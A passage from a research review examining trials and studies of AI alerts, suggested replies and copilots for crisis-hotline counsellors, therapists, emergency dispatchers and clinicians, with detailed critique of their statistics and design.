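A hotline could get most of the benefit by removing counsellors' names from the records it uses to evaluate the software. Supervisors could keep the named records for a short time and use them only for coaching, except when reviewing a death or serious injury. Counsellors should know these rules before the first alert appears. If they suspect that every warning counts against them, they may write to keep the forecast low, for example by putting off a blunt question about suicide.

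## Has live AI help changed what hotline counsellors do?

No hotline appears to have published an experiment testing whether early-warning alerts change what counsellors do. An experiment is necessary because a log of alerts and replies doesn't show what the counsellor would have written without the alerts. The closest evidence comes from tools that suggest replies to counsellors, and from a peer-support service whose moderators get alerts about suicidal messages.

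### What a fair test needs

A hotline can adapt the random comparison suggested earlier for pivotal moments by assigning whole chats at random. The forecaster runs on every chat, but in a random half the software hides the alerts and only records when they would have appeared. The hotline then compares outcomes between the two halves, such as the share of people who disengage. Random assignment spreads difficult chats and skilled counsellors roughly evenly, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the alerts.

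The silent records make the test much more efficient, because the hotline can compare only those chats in which an alert appeared or would have appeared. In the earlier example, the forecaster flagged about 36 chats in 100, and about 40% of those ended in disengagement. Suppose that alerts would cut this to 35%. A common rule of thumb gives the number of chats each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting such a difference:

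*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

where *p* is the average rate in the two groups and *d* is the difference between them. With *p* = 0.375 and *d* = 0.05, each group needs 1,500 flagged chats, which the hotline would get from about 8,300 chats in all. Without silent records, it would have to compare all its chats, including the 64 in every 100 that no alert could have affected. The difference would shrink to 1.8 percentage points, and the test would need about 15,000 chats.

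A large hotline could supply either number of chats. Crisis Text Line's archive, which Nguyen and colleagues used, holds more than 1.5 million conversations collected in under six years, or about 21,000 a month. At that rate, 8,300 chats would take about 12 days to collect, so a shortage of chats doesn't explain why nobody has published such a trial.

The comparison should start from the first alert in each chat, because a counsellor's reaction to it changes the conversation, and later alerts no longer come at comparable moments. The forecast itself shouldn't be the outcome, since counsellors might learn which phrases lower it without helping anyone. People who don't know which chats had alerts could rate the counsellors' replies to show whether the alerts changed what counsellors wrote. Disengagement and help-seekers' ratings would then show whether the change helped.

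### When learning hides the benefit

Counsellors may learn from the alerts and use what they learn in chats where the alerts are off. The more they do this, the more the trial would underestimate the alerts' benefit. Suppose that alerts cut disengagement in flagged chats from 40% to 30%, and that counsellors carry half of that improvement over to chats without alerts. Disengagement there would fall to 35%, and the trial would measure a benefit of 5 points instead of 10.

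Some evidence suggests that AI feedback can teach counsellors lasting skills. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to practise on simulated patients with or without AI feedback. Those who got feedback improved at asking questions and at reflecting back what the patient said. The study tested training, not live work, but counsellors who picked up these habits from live alerts would probably keep them after the alerts stopped.

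A hotline can avoid the problem by randomising counsellors instead of chats, so that the comparison group never sees an alert. The trial then needs more chats, because conversations with the same counsellor tend to resemble each other. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

where *m* is the number of flagged chats per counsellor and *r* is the correlation between two chats with the same counsellor. The Crisis Text Line scores discussed earlier implied an *r* of about 0.03. If each counsellor took 50 chats, of which 18 raised an alert, the factor would be 1.51 and the trial would need about 12,500 chats. That is 250 counsellors for about three months, which is harder to organise than 12 days of ordinary traffic but still feasible for a big service.

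One trial on a US hotline has used a design of this kind. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Use of Voice-Based AI in 988 Crisis Counseling* describes how the software company Lyssn tested its tool, LyssnCrisis, at ProtoCall, which answers 988 calls. For four weeks, the software assessed calls without giving feedback. Then a random group of call-takers got feedback on how they had assessed suicide risk, while the others continued with their usual supervision for 12 weeks before getting the feedback too. The first four weeks provide a baseline for each call-taker, and the comparison group can't learn from the AI feedback until the comparison is over.

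However, WKBW's *A multi-year project looks at how AI can help with the operation* explains that LyssnCrisis reviews recordings of calls, so it doesn't give early warnings and its feedback can improve only later calls. ClinicalTrialsFind's *Voice-Based AI to Scale Evaluation of Crisis Counseling in 988 Rollout* lists the trial as completed in October 2025 with 81 participants, but no results appear to have been published.

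### When success looks like a false alarm

When an alert helps a counsellor prevent a disengagement, it looks like a false alarm, so the more often alerts work, the less accurate they appear. Suppose that 40 of every 100 flagged chats in the silent group end in disengagement, giving the alerts a positive predictive value of 40%. In the other group, counsellors see the alerts and keep 10 of those 40 people in the conversation. Only 30 of the 100 flagged chats then end in disengagement, and the positive predictive value appears to fall to 30%. A manager who looked only at live alerts would conclude that the model had got worse.

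Retraining can make this worse, because the 10 rescued chats go into the archive as successes and the next model learns that their warning signs were harmless. A hotline could switch the alerts off in a small random share of chats to get data unaffected by them, both for measuring accuracy and for retraining. Switching them off seems acceptable for warnings about disengagement, which nobody has shown to help, but is much harder to justify for an alert that somebody may have taken an overdose.

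Conversely, risk alerts can look more accurate than they are if they prompt counsellors to ask about suicide more often, as Crisis Text Line's orange highlights may have done.

### The search for a trial

*Artificial Intelligence in Suicide Prevention* (2025) reviewed randomised trials published up to the end of May 2025. Out of 1,101 records, the reviewers found six trials with 793 participants. Only one tested live help for helpline counsellors, in the form of suggested replies at 113, the Dutch suicide prevention line. In another, software picked out distressed posts on the support app Koko and sent their writers a message about common obstacles to seeking help. Within hours, use of crisis services was 23% higher among people who got the message. This suggests that software can detect distress soon enough to prompt some action, but the trial didn't involve counsellors.

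The review excluded preprints and conference abstracts, so it could have missed work by computer scientists, who often publish in those forms. *Exploring Applications of AI in the Crisis Line Sector* will be broader. Its researchers searched seven databases and a trial registry in March 2026 and had 3,380 records to screen. Their results are due by winter 2027, and they still list whether AI is effective in crisis support as an open question. As of December 2026, no randomised test of early-warning alerts on a live hotline appears to have been published.

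### Suggested replies at the Dutch helpline

The trial at 113 is therefore the closest to a direct test. Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues (2021) designed an earlier version of the tool to help counsellors overcome writer's block and tried it on mock conversations (*Content-Based Recommender Support System for Counselors in a Suicide Prevention Chat Helpline*). The new version ran inside the counsellors' chat program. When a counsellor asked for help, the software turned the current messages into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents their meaning. It compared this with 91,252 embeddings from 3,816 past chats that people had rated well, and showed the replies from the five most similar situations.

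Salmi and colleagues randomised counsellors rather than chats, so the comparison group had no access to the tool and could not learn from it. After each of up to 10 shifts, counsellors in both groups rated how far they agreed that they had been able to handle difficult situations, on a scale from 1 to 10. This measures self-efficacy, or belief in one's own ability.

The researchers calculated that they needed 74 counsellors. Forty signed up, but only 15 of them completed any questionnaires, so the researchers recruited another 33 at the start of shifts. That made 48 counsellors, 27 with the tool and 21 without. According to the abstract, the counsellors rated 188 shifts, but the body of the paper reports 167 questionnaires. The figure of 188 is the number of times counsellors opened the tool, so the researchers probably confused the two in the abstract.

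Counsellors with the tool rated their confidence at 7.54 on average, and those without it at 7.9, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.36). Working back from these figures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 points lower with the tool to 0.4 points higher. The trial is fairly good evidence against a large gain in confidence, but it can't rule out a small one. Counsellors with the tool also completed fewer questionnaires, an average of 2.7 each compared with 4.4 in the other group. If counsellors tended to skip the form after a bad shift, the averages would not be comparable.

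The usage records are more informative. Two researchers read each conversation in which a counsellor had opened the tool. They agreed on whether it was the right moment to use it and whether any of the five suggestions was usable.

| What happened | Number of uses |
|---|---|
| Counsellor opened the tool | 188 |
| Data intact | 180 |
| Not during a greeting or goodbye | 152 |
| Also at the right moment in the exchange | 64 |
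| Also with at least one usable suggestion | 53 |
| Counsellor also copied or adapted a suggestion | 36 |

The tool gave usable information in 53 of 64 proper uses (83%), but counsellors took up a usable suggestion at a suitable moment in only 36 of all 180 uses (20%). Most of the other 144 uses fell short because of the poor timing described earlier, and in some cases the other person was still typing.

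An alert could fix part of this by choosing the moment for the counsellor. However, the tool also worked best on short questions and common situations, such as reluctance to tell loved ones about suicidal thoughts. It did worse with long, personal messages, which may well be the ones a struggling counsellor most needs help with. For these, it tended to find equally long examples that took time to read.

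Counsellors took 43.8 seconds to reply in chats where they used the tool and 47.3 seconds in other chats, but this difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.32). *Artificial Intelligence in Suicide Prevention* nevertheless reports that replies became faster. It also states that counsellors rated the suggestions as helpful 83% of the time, but the two researchers made that judgement.

Chats in which counsellors used the tool lasted 66 minutes on average, compared with 52 for the others. Salmi and colleagues think counsellors turned to it in harder conversations. That is plausible, but a longer chat also gives a counsellor more chances to open the tool, which would produce the same pattern even if difficulty made no difference.

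The trial did not measure whether people seeking help felt better, stayed longer or found the chat more useful. The researchers could have compared the two groups' ratings from the forms that 113 already asks people to fill in before and after a chat. They had used these ratings to choose which old conversations went into the tool. The trial also did not compare the quality of the two groups' replies, so the 36 uptakes show that counsellors used the suggestions, but not whether the suggestions improved their replies.

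### An older trial that did compare the replies

*Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a study from Sharma's group at the University of Washington, tested a writing aid called HAILEY with 300 volunteers from TalkLife. TalkLife is a peer-support site where people post about their troubles and others respond. Each participant wrote replies to 10 existing posts. Everyone had a short lesson on empathy first, but only a randomly chosen group could use HAILEY.

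HAILEY showed a small prompt above the text box. If the participant clicked on it, the software suggested sentences to add or replace, such as replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" Because it worked on the participant's own draft, it avoided much of the timing problem at 113.

Other TalkLife users then compared replies from the two groups. They preferred those written with HAILEY 47% of the time and those written without it 37% of the time, and rated the rest as equal. A separate AI model that scores empathy from 0 to 6 gave the HAILEY group an average of 1.77 and the others 1.48, a gain of 19.6% but only 0.29 points. HAILEY's developers had trained it to increase the empathy expressed in messages, so this score was likely to favour it. The human preferences are better evidence, and they show a modest advantage for HAILEY.

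Participants who found the task difficult seemed to gain the most. They scored an average of 1.74 with HAILEY and 1.25 without it, while everyone else averaged 1.79 and 1.60. With HAILEY, they therefore scored nearly as high as the rest, which is what a hotline would want from an alert for new volunteers. But the researchers asked about difficulty only at the end, when HAILEY might already have affected the answers, so people who reported difficulty with HAILEY may differ from those who reported it without HAILEY.

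Around 22% of the participants whose use of HAILEY the researchers could classify never asked it for help. They also wrote the least empathic replies, with an average score of 1.13. They may have been less interested in the task, so their low scores don't show that using HAILEY would have helped them.

The trial is still the best evidence that live AI help can change what a supporter writes, because it used random assignment and compared the messages themselves. But its conditions were much easier than those of a hotline chat. The researchers removed posts about suicide and self-harm, nobody was waiting for an answer, and the people who wrote the posts never saw the replies. Each exchange also ended after one message, so the trial can't show whether a more empathic sentence would have kept anyone talking.

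### A copilot on an Indian WhatsApp line

Much larger numbers come from a free crisis line in India that counsellors run over WhatsApp. In March 2025, the line added a copilot, a tool that drafts a whole reply when the counsellor asks for one. The draft appears in a separate panel, and the counsellor can send it, edit it or throw it away. Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, report that more than 200 counsellors had access to it, across more than 200,000 conversations. (Swaminathan also led the study of Cerebral's crisis detector, and one of the other researchers works for the foundation that runs the line.)

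The study combined 20 interviews, 8 sessions observing counsellors at work, a survey of 56 counsellors and an analysis of 27,778 edited drafts. Everyone could use the copilot, so there was no comparison group.

In the survey, 98.2% of counsellors called the copilot helpful, 89.3% expected to keep using it, 80.4% felt it made them more efficient and 78.6% felt it reduced their stress. However, the survey went only to people who had used the copilot for at least a month, which excluded anyone who gave up sooner. The helpfulness question was also unbalanced, because its middle option was "somewhat helpful" rather than neutral. Only 54% agreed that moving to the copilot suited their approach to counselling, which may be a better guide to how comfortable they were with it.

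Counsellors' edits should show how they used the drafts, but the paper doesn't report how many drafts they rejected and how many they sent almost unchanged. The researchers started with 94,209 messages and set aside 70.5% of them, a group that includes both kinds. Without separate counts, readers can't tell whether counsellors mostly sent the software's words or mostly ignored them.

In the remaining 27,778 messages, the most common edit was removing a question, which counsellors did in 55% of cases. They removed an expression of empathy in 33.5% and added one in only 7.5%. Yet in the survey's open questions, empathetic wording was the benefit that counsellors mentioned most. The copilot's empathetic wording may have reminded counsellors to acknowledge a feeling but been too long. A language model sorted the edits into these categories. The researchers checked a random sample by hand but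 did not report how often the model was right.

The deleted questions fit a complaint from the interviews that the copilot moved on to coping mechanisms too soon. *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations* linked this kind of rushing to lower ratings on Crisis Text Line. Counsellors slowed the pace by deleting the questions, but a counsellor who was tired or busy with three chats might have left them in.

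Some counsellors also thought the drafts sounded robotic. The study can't show whether people seeking help noticed. Their suspicions are an unreliable guide anyway, because *Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) found that people contacting the same line suspected AI in 1.5% of chats that used none.

### Did the copilot catch what counsellors missed?

The finding most relevant to early warnings is that the copilot sometimes drew counsellors' attention to things they had overlooked. One counsellor had not noticed that a client's husband was absent until a draft mentioned it, and then saw the situation differently. Another began to explore a client's relationship with their mother after the copilot mentioned it. Both counsellors changed direction in response, which is what a good alert is meant to achieve.

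Pham and colleagues found accounts of this kind in 14 of the 20 interviews. The true number could be lower, because three people coded each interview and a theme counted if any one of them marked it. Under the same rule, 75% of interviewees were current users of the copilot, 25% were former users and 25% had never used it, which adds up to 125%. We also can't tell from the interviews how often such catches happened. A counsellor would remember one striking case from hundreds of chats, but would be less likely to remember the times when the copilot also missed something. About 18% of survey respondents complained, without being specifically asked, that the copilot lacked context.

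Opinions divided most sharply over high-risk chats. About 68% of respondents agreed that the copilot helped them keep clients physically safe. But 11 of the 56 named suicide and self-harm as the area where it helped most, while 8 named it as the area where it helped least. Some wrote that editing a draft took too long in an emergency, or that the copilot was poor at detecting suicidal thoughts.

New counsellors were the most sceptical. Only 9 of the 20 with less than six months' experience thought the copilot helped with safety, compared with 29 of the 36 others. This is surprising, since newcomers might be expected to need the most help. Workload could be part of the reason. One experienced counsellor who often handled three clients at once valued the copilot's suggested extra safety checks. A newcomer who took one client at a time preferred to concentrate on the person in high-risk cases,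 and expected to write a better reply than the copilot would. If workload is the reason, a hotline should give more alerts to counsellors with several chats open, whatever their experience.

More than half of the interviewees worried about losing their skills. Pham and colleagues suggest replacing full drafts with smaller prompts, such as a single empathetic phrase or a safety flag. That would make the copilot much more like an alert, although they note that nobody knows whether smaller prompts would save as much time.

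The study did not measure whether the people seeking help were any better off. Pham and colleagues write that earlier work at the same hotline had shown better counselling on 23 separate measures when counsellors used a copilot. They give no reference, and no such study appears to be public, so the claim deserves little weight until readers can check how the comparison was made. If counsellors chose when to use the copilot, they may have chosen the easier chats, or the ones where they had time to think. If the researchers compared chats from before and after its introduction, other changes in the meantime could have contributed to the improvement. The 23 measures also aren't 23 independent pieces of evidence, because a rater who likes polished sentences might give higher marks on all of them.

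### Live alerts at Supportiv

Supportiv, a US company, uses live alerts in its anonymous group chats. Each chat has up to five people with similar problems and a trained moderator who guides the conversation. A language model checks messages as they arrive and flags possible suicidal thoughts to the moderator. If the moderator shares the concern, they ask, "Do you want to kill yourself right now?" Anyone who answers yes, or can't commit to staying safe for the next 24 hours, leaves the group and gets a page of crisis lines and emergency contacts.

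*Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026) covers 169,181 of these chats from 2024. All of its authors are current or former Supportiv employees. They compared the model's flags with the moderators' judgements.

| | Moderator judged someone suicidal | Moderator did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model raised a flag | 12,602 | 14,735 |
| Model raised no flag | 1,799 | 140,666 |

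The sensitivity was 87.5% and the positive predictive value was 46%. Moderators received about 75 flags a day across the service and judged about 40 of them false. The paper reports suicidal thoughts in 3.19% of live chats, but that figure is the number of cases divided by the number of individual visits. Dividing by the number of chats gives about 8.5%. Roughly one chat in six had a flag.

These accuracy figures depend on the judgements of moderators who could see the model's flags. A flag may have prompted a moderator to ask a question that confirmed it, and the table counts anyone missed by both the model and the moderator as a correct negative. The researchers used a second language model to check the moderators' judgements and report that disagreements were rare. They also write that nobody the model cleared had suicidal thoughts, but their table lists 1,799 missed cases.

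The table shows that moderators rejected 54% of the software's flags, so they weren't simply following it. They also identified 1,799 cases without its help. This could somewhat reassure a hotline considering live risk alerts, although nobody knows how many of the rejected flags were correct.

The company's main evidence of a benefit is speed. In 81% of cases in which someone had active suicidal thoughts, the model raised its flag before the moderator asked the question, and the moderator asked it an average of 71 seconds after the flag. But the model can flag a message the instant it arrives, while a moderator has to read it, think and type, so the flag would come first in most cases even if moderators ignored it. The time saved depends on how long moderators would have taken without the flag. It would be substantial if they would have taken five minutes, but almost nothing if they would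 have taken 75 seconds.

The study has no chats without AI, so it cannot show whether live AI help changed what counsellors do. It compares people with suicidal thoughts to people without them, and people who saw someone else disclose such thoughts to people who did not, but all of these groups used the same service with the same software. The paper also reports that signs of depression in people's messages fell by up to 29% over a chat, but without chats that had no AI, that fall cannot be credited to the alerts. Part of it would probably have happened anyway, because the researchers included a chat only if one of the person's first three messages scored at least 5 out of 10 for the emotion in question, and people selected at a low point tend to look better soon afterwards. The analysis of emotions also left out everyone with active suicidal thoughts, the people for whom the alerts matter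 most.

Sharing crisis resources took longer than detecting the risk. After asking their last question about risk, moderators took 245 seconds on average to share the resources, more than three times as long as the gap between the flag and the first question. According to the paper, moderators and other group members often kept talking with the person during that time to check the risk and calm them down. An earlier flag would not shorten this part of the response, which might be the part that helps the person most.

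## Do warnings change outcomes in similar settings?

Researchers in other fields have tested warnings more thoroughly than any hotline has. Psychotherapists get alerts about clients who aren't improving, emergency dispatchers about possible cardiac arrests, and doctors about patients at risk of suicide. People arguing online have tried a tool that warns them when a discussion is turning hostile. In all four settings, software warns a person who then has to decide what to do. The software's accuracy doesn't reliably predict whether that person will act differently.

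### Therapy clients who are not on track

In 2001, the psychologist Michael Lambert and colleagues introduced a warning system for psychotherapy that many clinics have since copied. A typical version works like this:

1. The client fills in a questionnaire before each session, often the 45-item Outcome Questionnaire.
2. Software compares the score with the usual course of recovery among earlier clients.
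3. If the client is doing much worse than expected, the therapist gets an alert that the client is "not on track".
4. In some versions, further questions look for the obstacle, such as low motivation or a strained relationship with the therapist, and the therapist gets suggestions for dealing with it. These additions are called clinical support tools.

Therapists seem to need warnings. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which therapists were asked to predict which of 550 clients would get worse. They picked 3, but 40 got worse.

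The largest meta-analysis, *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out* (de Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021), combines 58 studies, most of them randomised trials, with 21,699 patients in total. Symptoms fell more when therapists received feedback than when they didn't, by *d* = 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.20). Here *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. If you picked one patient at random from each group, the patient whose therapist received feedback would have improved more about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if feedback had no effect.

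Even this small effect may be an overestimate. In most studies, the questionnaire that produced the feedback also measured the outcome, so clients and therapists may have paid special attention to its items. Studies with a separate outcome measure found an effect of 0.08, with an interval that just reaches zero.

Dropout is the outcome closest to disengagement on a hotline. In the 39 studies that reported it, 24.5% of clients dropped out without feedback and 20.9% with it, or about one fewer dropout for every 28 clients. The odds ratio was 1.19 in favour of feedback (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.38). The odds ratio was almost the same in the randomised trials alone, but the confidence interval included no effect. The dropout figures also include people who left the study but stayed in treatment.

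Early results were stronger. *Efficacy of immediate patient feedback in emergency psychiatry*, which describes a trial in a Dutch crisis team, cites an analysis of nine trials that concluded feedback could halve the number of clients who get worse. In the 26 studies that the 2021 meta-analysis could use for this question, the share of clients who got worse fell only from 5.4% to 4.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Two of the early meta-analyses covered only trials by Lambert's own group, and more recent studies have tended to find smaller effects.

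### Does advice make the alert work better?

Alerts are meant to help clients who are not on track, and for these clients the effect depended on what the therapist received.

| Feedback to the therapist | Studies | Effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 5 | 0.04 | −0.18 to 0.25 |
| Scores compared with expected recovery | 16 | 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.21 |
| The same, plus clinical support tools | 6 | 0.36 | 0.22 to 0.50 |

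On these figures, adding advice to a warning triples the benefit. With *d* = 0.36, a client with feedback would do better than one without it about 60% of the time.

However, this comparison is between different studies, and those with support tools may have differed in other ways. Two of the trials that tested the tools took their comparison groups from earlier research. Among clients who were not on track, studies co-written by a developer of the feedback system also found larger effects. For preventing clients from getting worse, systems with support tools did no better than those that only compared scores with expected recovery.

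*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Measurement Feedback Systems* (Rognstad, Wentzel-Larsen and colleagues, 2022) is more recent and covers 39 studies with 13,807 patients. Its overall effect of 0.14 is almost identical to that of the earlier analysis. Its estimate for clients who are not on track is higher, at 0.29, but the interval runs from 0.11 to 0.46, so the two analyses don't really conflict.

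Two trials offer some evidence on alerts without advice. The 2024 review by de Jong and colleagues describes a British trial in which only one group of therapists could see the risk signals, and their clients who were not on track did better. But those therapists had also learned how to work through obstacles with a supervisor. The review cites a Chilean trial as evidence that a signal alone doesn't help and may demoralise therapists. However, the 2021 meta-analysis classifies the feedback in that trial as scores only, so the trial may not be a good test of warnings.

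According to the 2024 review, up to half of therapists don't use the feedback in treatment decisions, even during trials, and in one trial a third never opened a report. The average effect therefore includes many clients whose therapists may have done nothing with the information, so a hotline that got its counsellors to read every alert might see a larger effect.

Most of the other differences between the settings favour therapy. The therapist knows the client, usually has days to think before the next session, and can ask a colleague. The alert is based on the client's own answers rather than a guess from their messages. The effect was also smallest in studies of severely ill patients, including those in emergency psychiatric care, where it was 0.06 and not statistically significant. Still, *Progress feedback narrows the gap between more and less effective therapists*, an analysis of six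 trials with 131 therapists, offers some hope for volunteer-staffed services, because less effective volunteers may have the most to gain.

### An accurate alert that changed almost nothing

An emergency dispatcher has far less time than a therapist. If a caller describes someone who has collapsed and isn't breathing normally, the dispatcher has to recognise a cardiac arrest, send help and tell the caller how to do chest compressions. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues tested an alert for cardiac arrest at Copenhagen's emergency service, where nurses and paramedics take about 130,000 calls a year (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021).

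The software analysed each call and updated its estimate every second. When the estimate passed a threshold, the software randomly either showed an alert on the dispatcher's main screen or silently recorded the time, as in the silent-record design described in the previous section. The alert was conspicuous but didn't stop the dispatcher from working. Dispatchers could ignore it, but if they accepted it, they had to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately.

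The software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests in the 169,049 calls it processed, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. The trial then compared 654 calls in which the software had correctly suspected an arrest.

| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher started instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

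None of the differences was statistically significant. For recognition, the 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from about 1.6 percentage points worse with the alert to 6.8 points better, so a modest benefit is possible but not established. The trial also did not test whether more patients survived.

Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points in recognising these arrests, because the model had beaten dispatchers by that much in an earlier study. But with the alerts hidden, dispatchers missed only 9.5% of the arrests, so even a perfect response to every alert could not have produced such a gain. Many of the other arrests that dispatchers missed were presumably hard for the software too, and it can't alert them to a case it misses.

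The alert also didn't help dispatchers recognise the arrest much sooner. They recognised it about 20 seconds after a visible alert and about 22 seconds after a hidden one.

However, the lack of room for improvement only partly explains the result. At the rate in the comparison group, dispatchers would have missed about 30 of the 318 arrests for which they saw an alert. They missed 22. Even if that improvement was real, dispatchers still missed nearly three quarters of the arrests for which an alert could have made a difference.

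Most alerts were false, which could be part of the reason. Cardiac arrests made up 0.7% of calls, and only 17.8% of the software's alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. The software also didn't explain its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so dispatchers could check them only against the call itself. Blomberg and colleagues think they should have trained dispatchers more. The same dispatchers took calls with and without visible alerts, so they may have learned from the alerts to listen for signs they used to miss.

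Acting on every alert would have caught all 54 missed cardiac arrests in the two groups. It would also have sent about 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or 28 for each extra arrest recognised. That might be justified for cardiac arrest, where minutes matter and an unnecessary ambulance mostly burdens the service, but the same number of unwanted emergency visits to people who had texted a hotline would be much harder to defend.

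Little research has followed on the same question. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (2026), a systematic review, includes only three studies on recognising an arrest or starting the emergency response. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (2026) includes five studies of dispatch decisions, one of them a randomised trial. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) is a Swedish trial of a task more like ranking a hotline's queue. It compares dispatchers with and without a risk score when there are too few ambulances, to see whether the score helps them send the first free ambulance to the patient most likely to get worse.

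The value of alerts to a hotline therefore depends on how many cases the model catches that staff miss, and on what staff then do about them.

### Pop-ups in a clinic

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared interruptive and passive alerts in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. These clinics had much more room for improvement than the first two settings because they did not routinely ask every patient about suicide, even though some neurological diseases raise the risk of it.

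When a patient checked in, software used their diagnoses, medication, past visits and demographic details to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. In 596 of 7,732 visits, the estimate was at least 2%. In a random half of these visits, the clinician got a pop-up window. In the other half, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a panel beside the patient's record, and the clinician could hover over them to open the same window. The window offered a standard set of questions about suicide.

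| | Pop-up (289 visits) | Passive marker (307 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Records show an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The rate of choosing to assess was about 11 times as high, a very large effect for a change in how the software displays a warning. Walsh and colleagues describe the rate as 18-fold higher, but that figure is the odds ratio (17.70, 95% confidence interval 6.42 to 48.79), which exaggerates the difference in rates when events are common.

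The first row of the table somewhat favours the pop-up, because clinicians recorded their choice in the window. A doctor who noticed the passive marker and asked the patient about suicide without using the window would not have counted. The second row comes from the patients' records, so it should be fairer. But all the recorded assessments in that row (63 and 11) came from clinicians who had used the window. Either no other clinicians recorded assessments, or the count left theirs out.

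A year earlier, without any alert, 8% of visits by similar patients had led to a recorded assessment. The pop-up therefore seems to have nearly tripled the rate, while the passive marker was no better than having no alert. The comparison with the previous year isn't randomised, and if the trial's count left out some assessments, the passive marker may have done better than it seems.

Only about half of the clinicians who chose to assess recorded doing so. Some may have asked but not written it down. Others may have clicked the button just to close the window, in which case the 42% would reflect clicks more than actual assessments.

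Nobody in the trial had a recorded suicide attempt, hospital admission or emergency visit for mental illness in the next 30 days, so the trial can't show whether the alerts prevented any of these outcomes. The model's average predicted risk was about 3.4%, which implies roughly 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Some patients may have gone to other hospitals, but a gap this large suggests that the model greatly overestimated the risk for this group. The pop-up still changed what clinicians did, so an alert can get people to act even when its estimate is wrong.

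It is also uncertain whether more assessments would lead to fewer suicides. *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* notes that nobody has established the effectiveness of the care that follows such alerts. A larger trial, described in *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (2025), could help by comparing a suicide risk model with usual care in three US health systems. In a stepped-wedge trial, sites switch to the new system one after another in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison.

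The result supports interrupting hotline counsellors when someone may be in immediate danger, as suggested earlier. But a reminder to ask about suicide would probably change less on a hotline, because counsellors usually have suicide in mind already, while a neurologist discussing a tremor or a headache may not. The clinicians also got only about four pop-ups each in six months, and their patients were not waiting for a chat reply.

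### A warning while you write

ConvoWizard is the software most like a conversation alert for counsellors. It is a browser extension that gives two kinds of feedback when a user starts to write a reply. In *Thread With Caution*, Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2022) tested it on ChangeMyView, the Reddit debate forum.

The first is about the discussion so far. The CRAFT forecaster estimates how likely the next comment is to be uncivil. If the estimate is above 0.55, the threshold from the paper that introduced CRAFT, the user sees a warning on a red background. The second is about the user's own draft. Every five seconds, the software makes a new forecast with the draft included. The background turns red if the draft raises the risk, and green if it lowers the risk in a discussion that was already tense. The wording mentions only "tension" and doesn't tell the user what to do,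 because Chang and colleagues didn't want the tool to assign blame.

In the first phase, 47 people used ConvoWizard for a month and filled in a survey. The second phase lasted two months, and 14 people finished it. For each post in this phase, the software randomly showed or withheld its feedback. Chang and colleagues then matched replies that the same user wrote with and without feedback at similar levels of risk, which gave 334 pairs.

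In tense discussions, users made several changes when they could see the feedback:

| Replies in tense discussions | Feedback hidden | Feedback shown |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent writing | 174.2 seconds | 189.5 seconds |
| Share of replies classed as formal | 81.8% | 87.1% |
| Share of sentences that were questions | 15.3% | 20.4% |

All three differences are statistically significant, though the paper gives no confidence intervals. The replies were not significantly longer, so participants probably spent the extra 15 seconds thinking or rewording. They described doing both, and one wrote, "I kept rewording my reply until it stopped showing up orange."

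Chang and colleagues attribute the extra time to the warnings because the difference in calm discussions was not significant. But users still spent 7% longer on replies in calm discussions (133.4 seconds instead of 124.3), compared with 9% longer in tense ones, so the warnings may have added little to the effect of having the tool on the screen. The statistics are also based on very few people, so a few enthusiastic users could have had a large influence.

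The forecast risk tended to fall as users wrote with the feedback on and rise with it off, but both trends were tiny (correlations of −0.06 and 0.05). The same model produced the feedback and scored the result, so a user who learned which words turned the box red could improve the score without making the reply friendlier. One participant reported avoiding the word "you" for this reason, even in messages that weren't confrontational.

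In the survey, about 77% of participants found the feedback on their drafts at least somewhat useful, and 54% thought it had stopped them from posting something they would have regretted. But 62% said false positives were a common problem, compared with 34% for missed tension. The participants had volunteered to test the civility tool, so they were probably more patient with it than most people would be.

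Some of the complaints are directly relevant to hotline alerts. Nearly half of the participants wanted more transparency, and one said they had to rethink a whole statement without knowing what was wrong with it. A counsellor who saw an unexplained warning of disengagement would have the same problem and less time to solve it. Another participant stopped paying much attention to the draft feedback because its verdict kept changing. Deferring alerts, as described earlier, might have reduced these changes.

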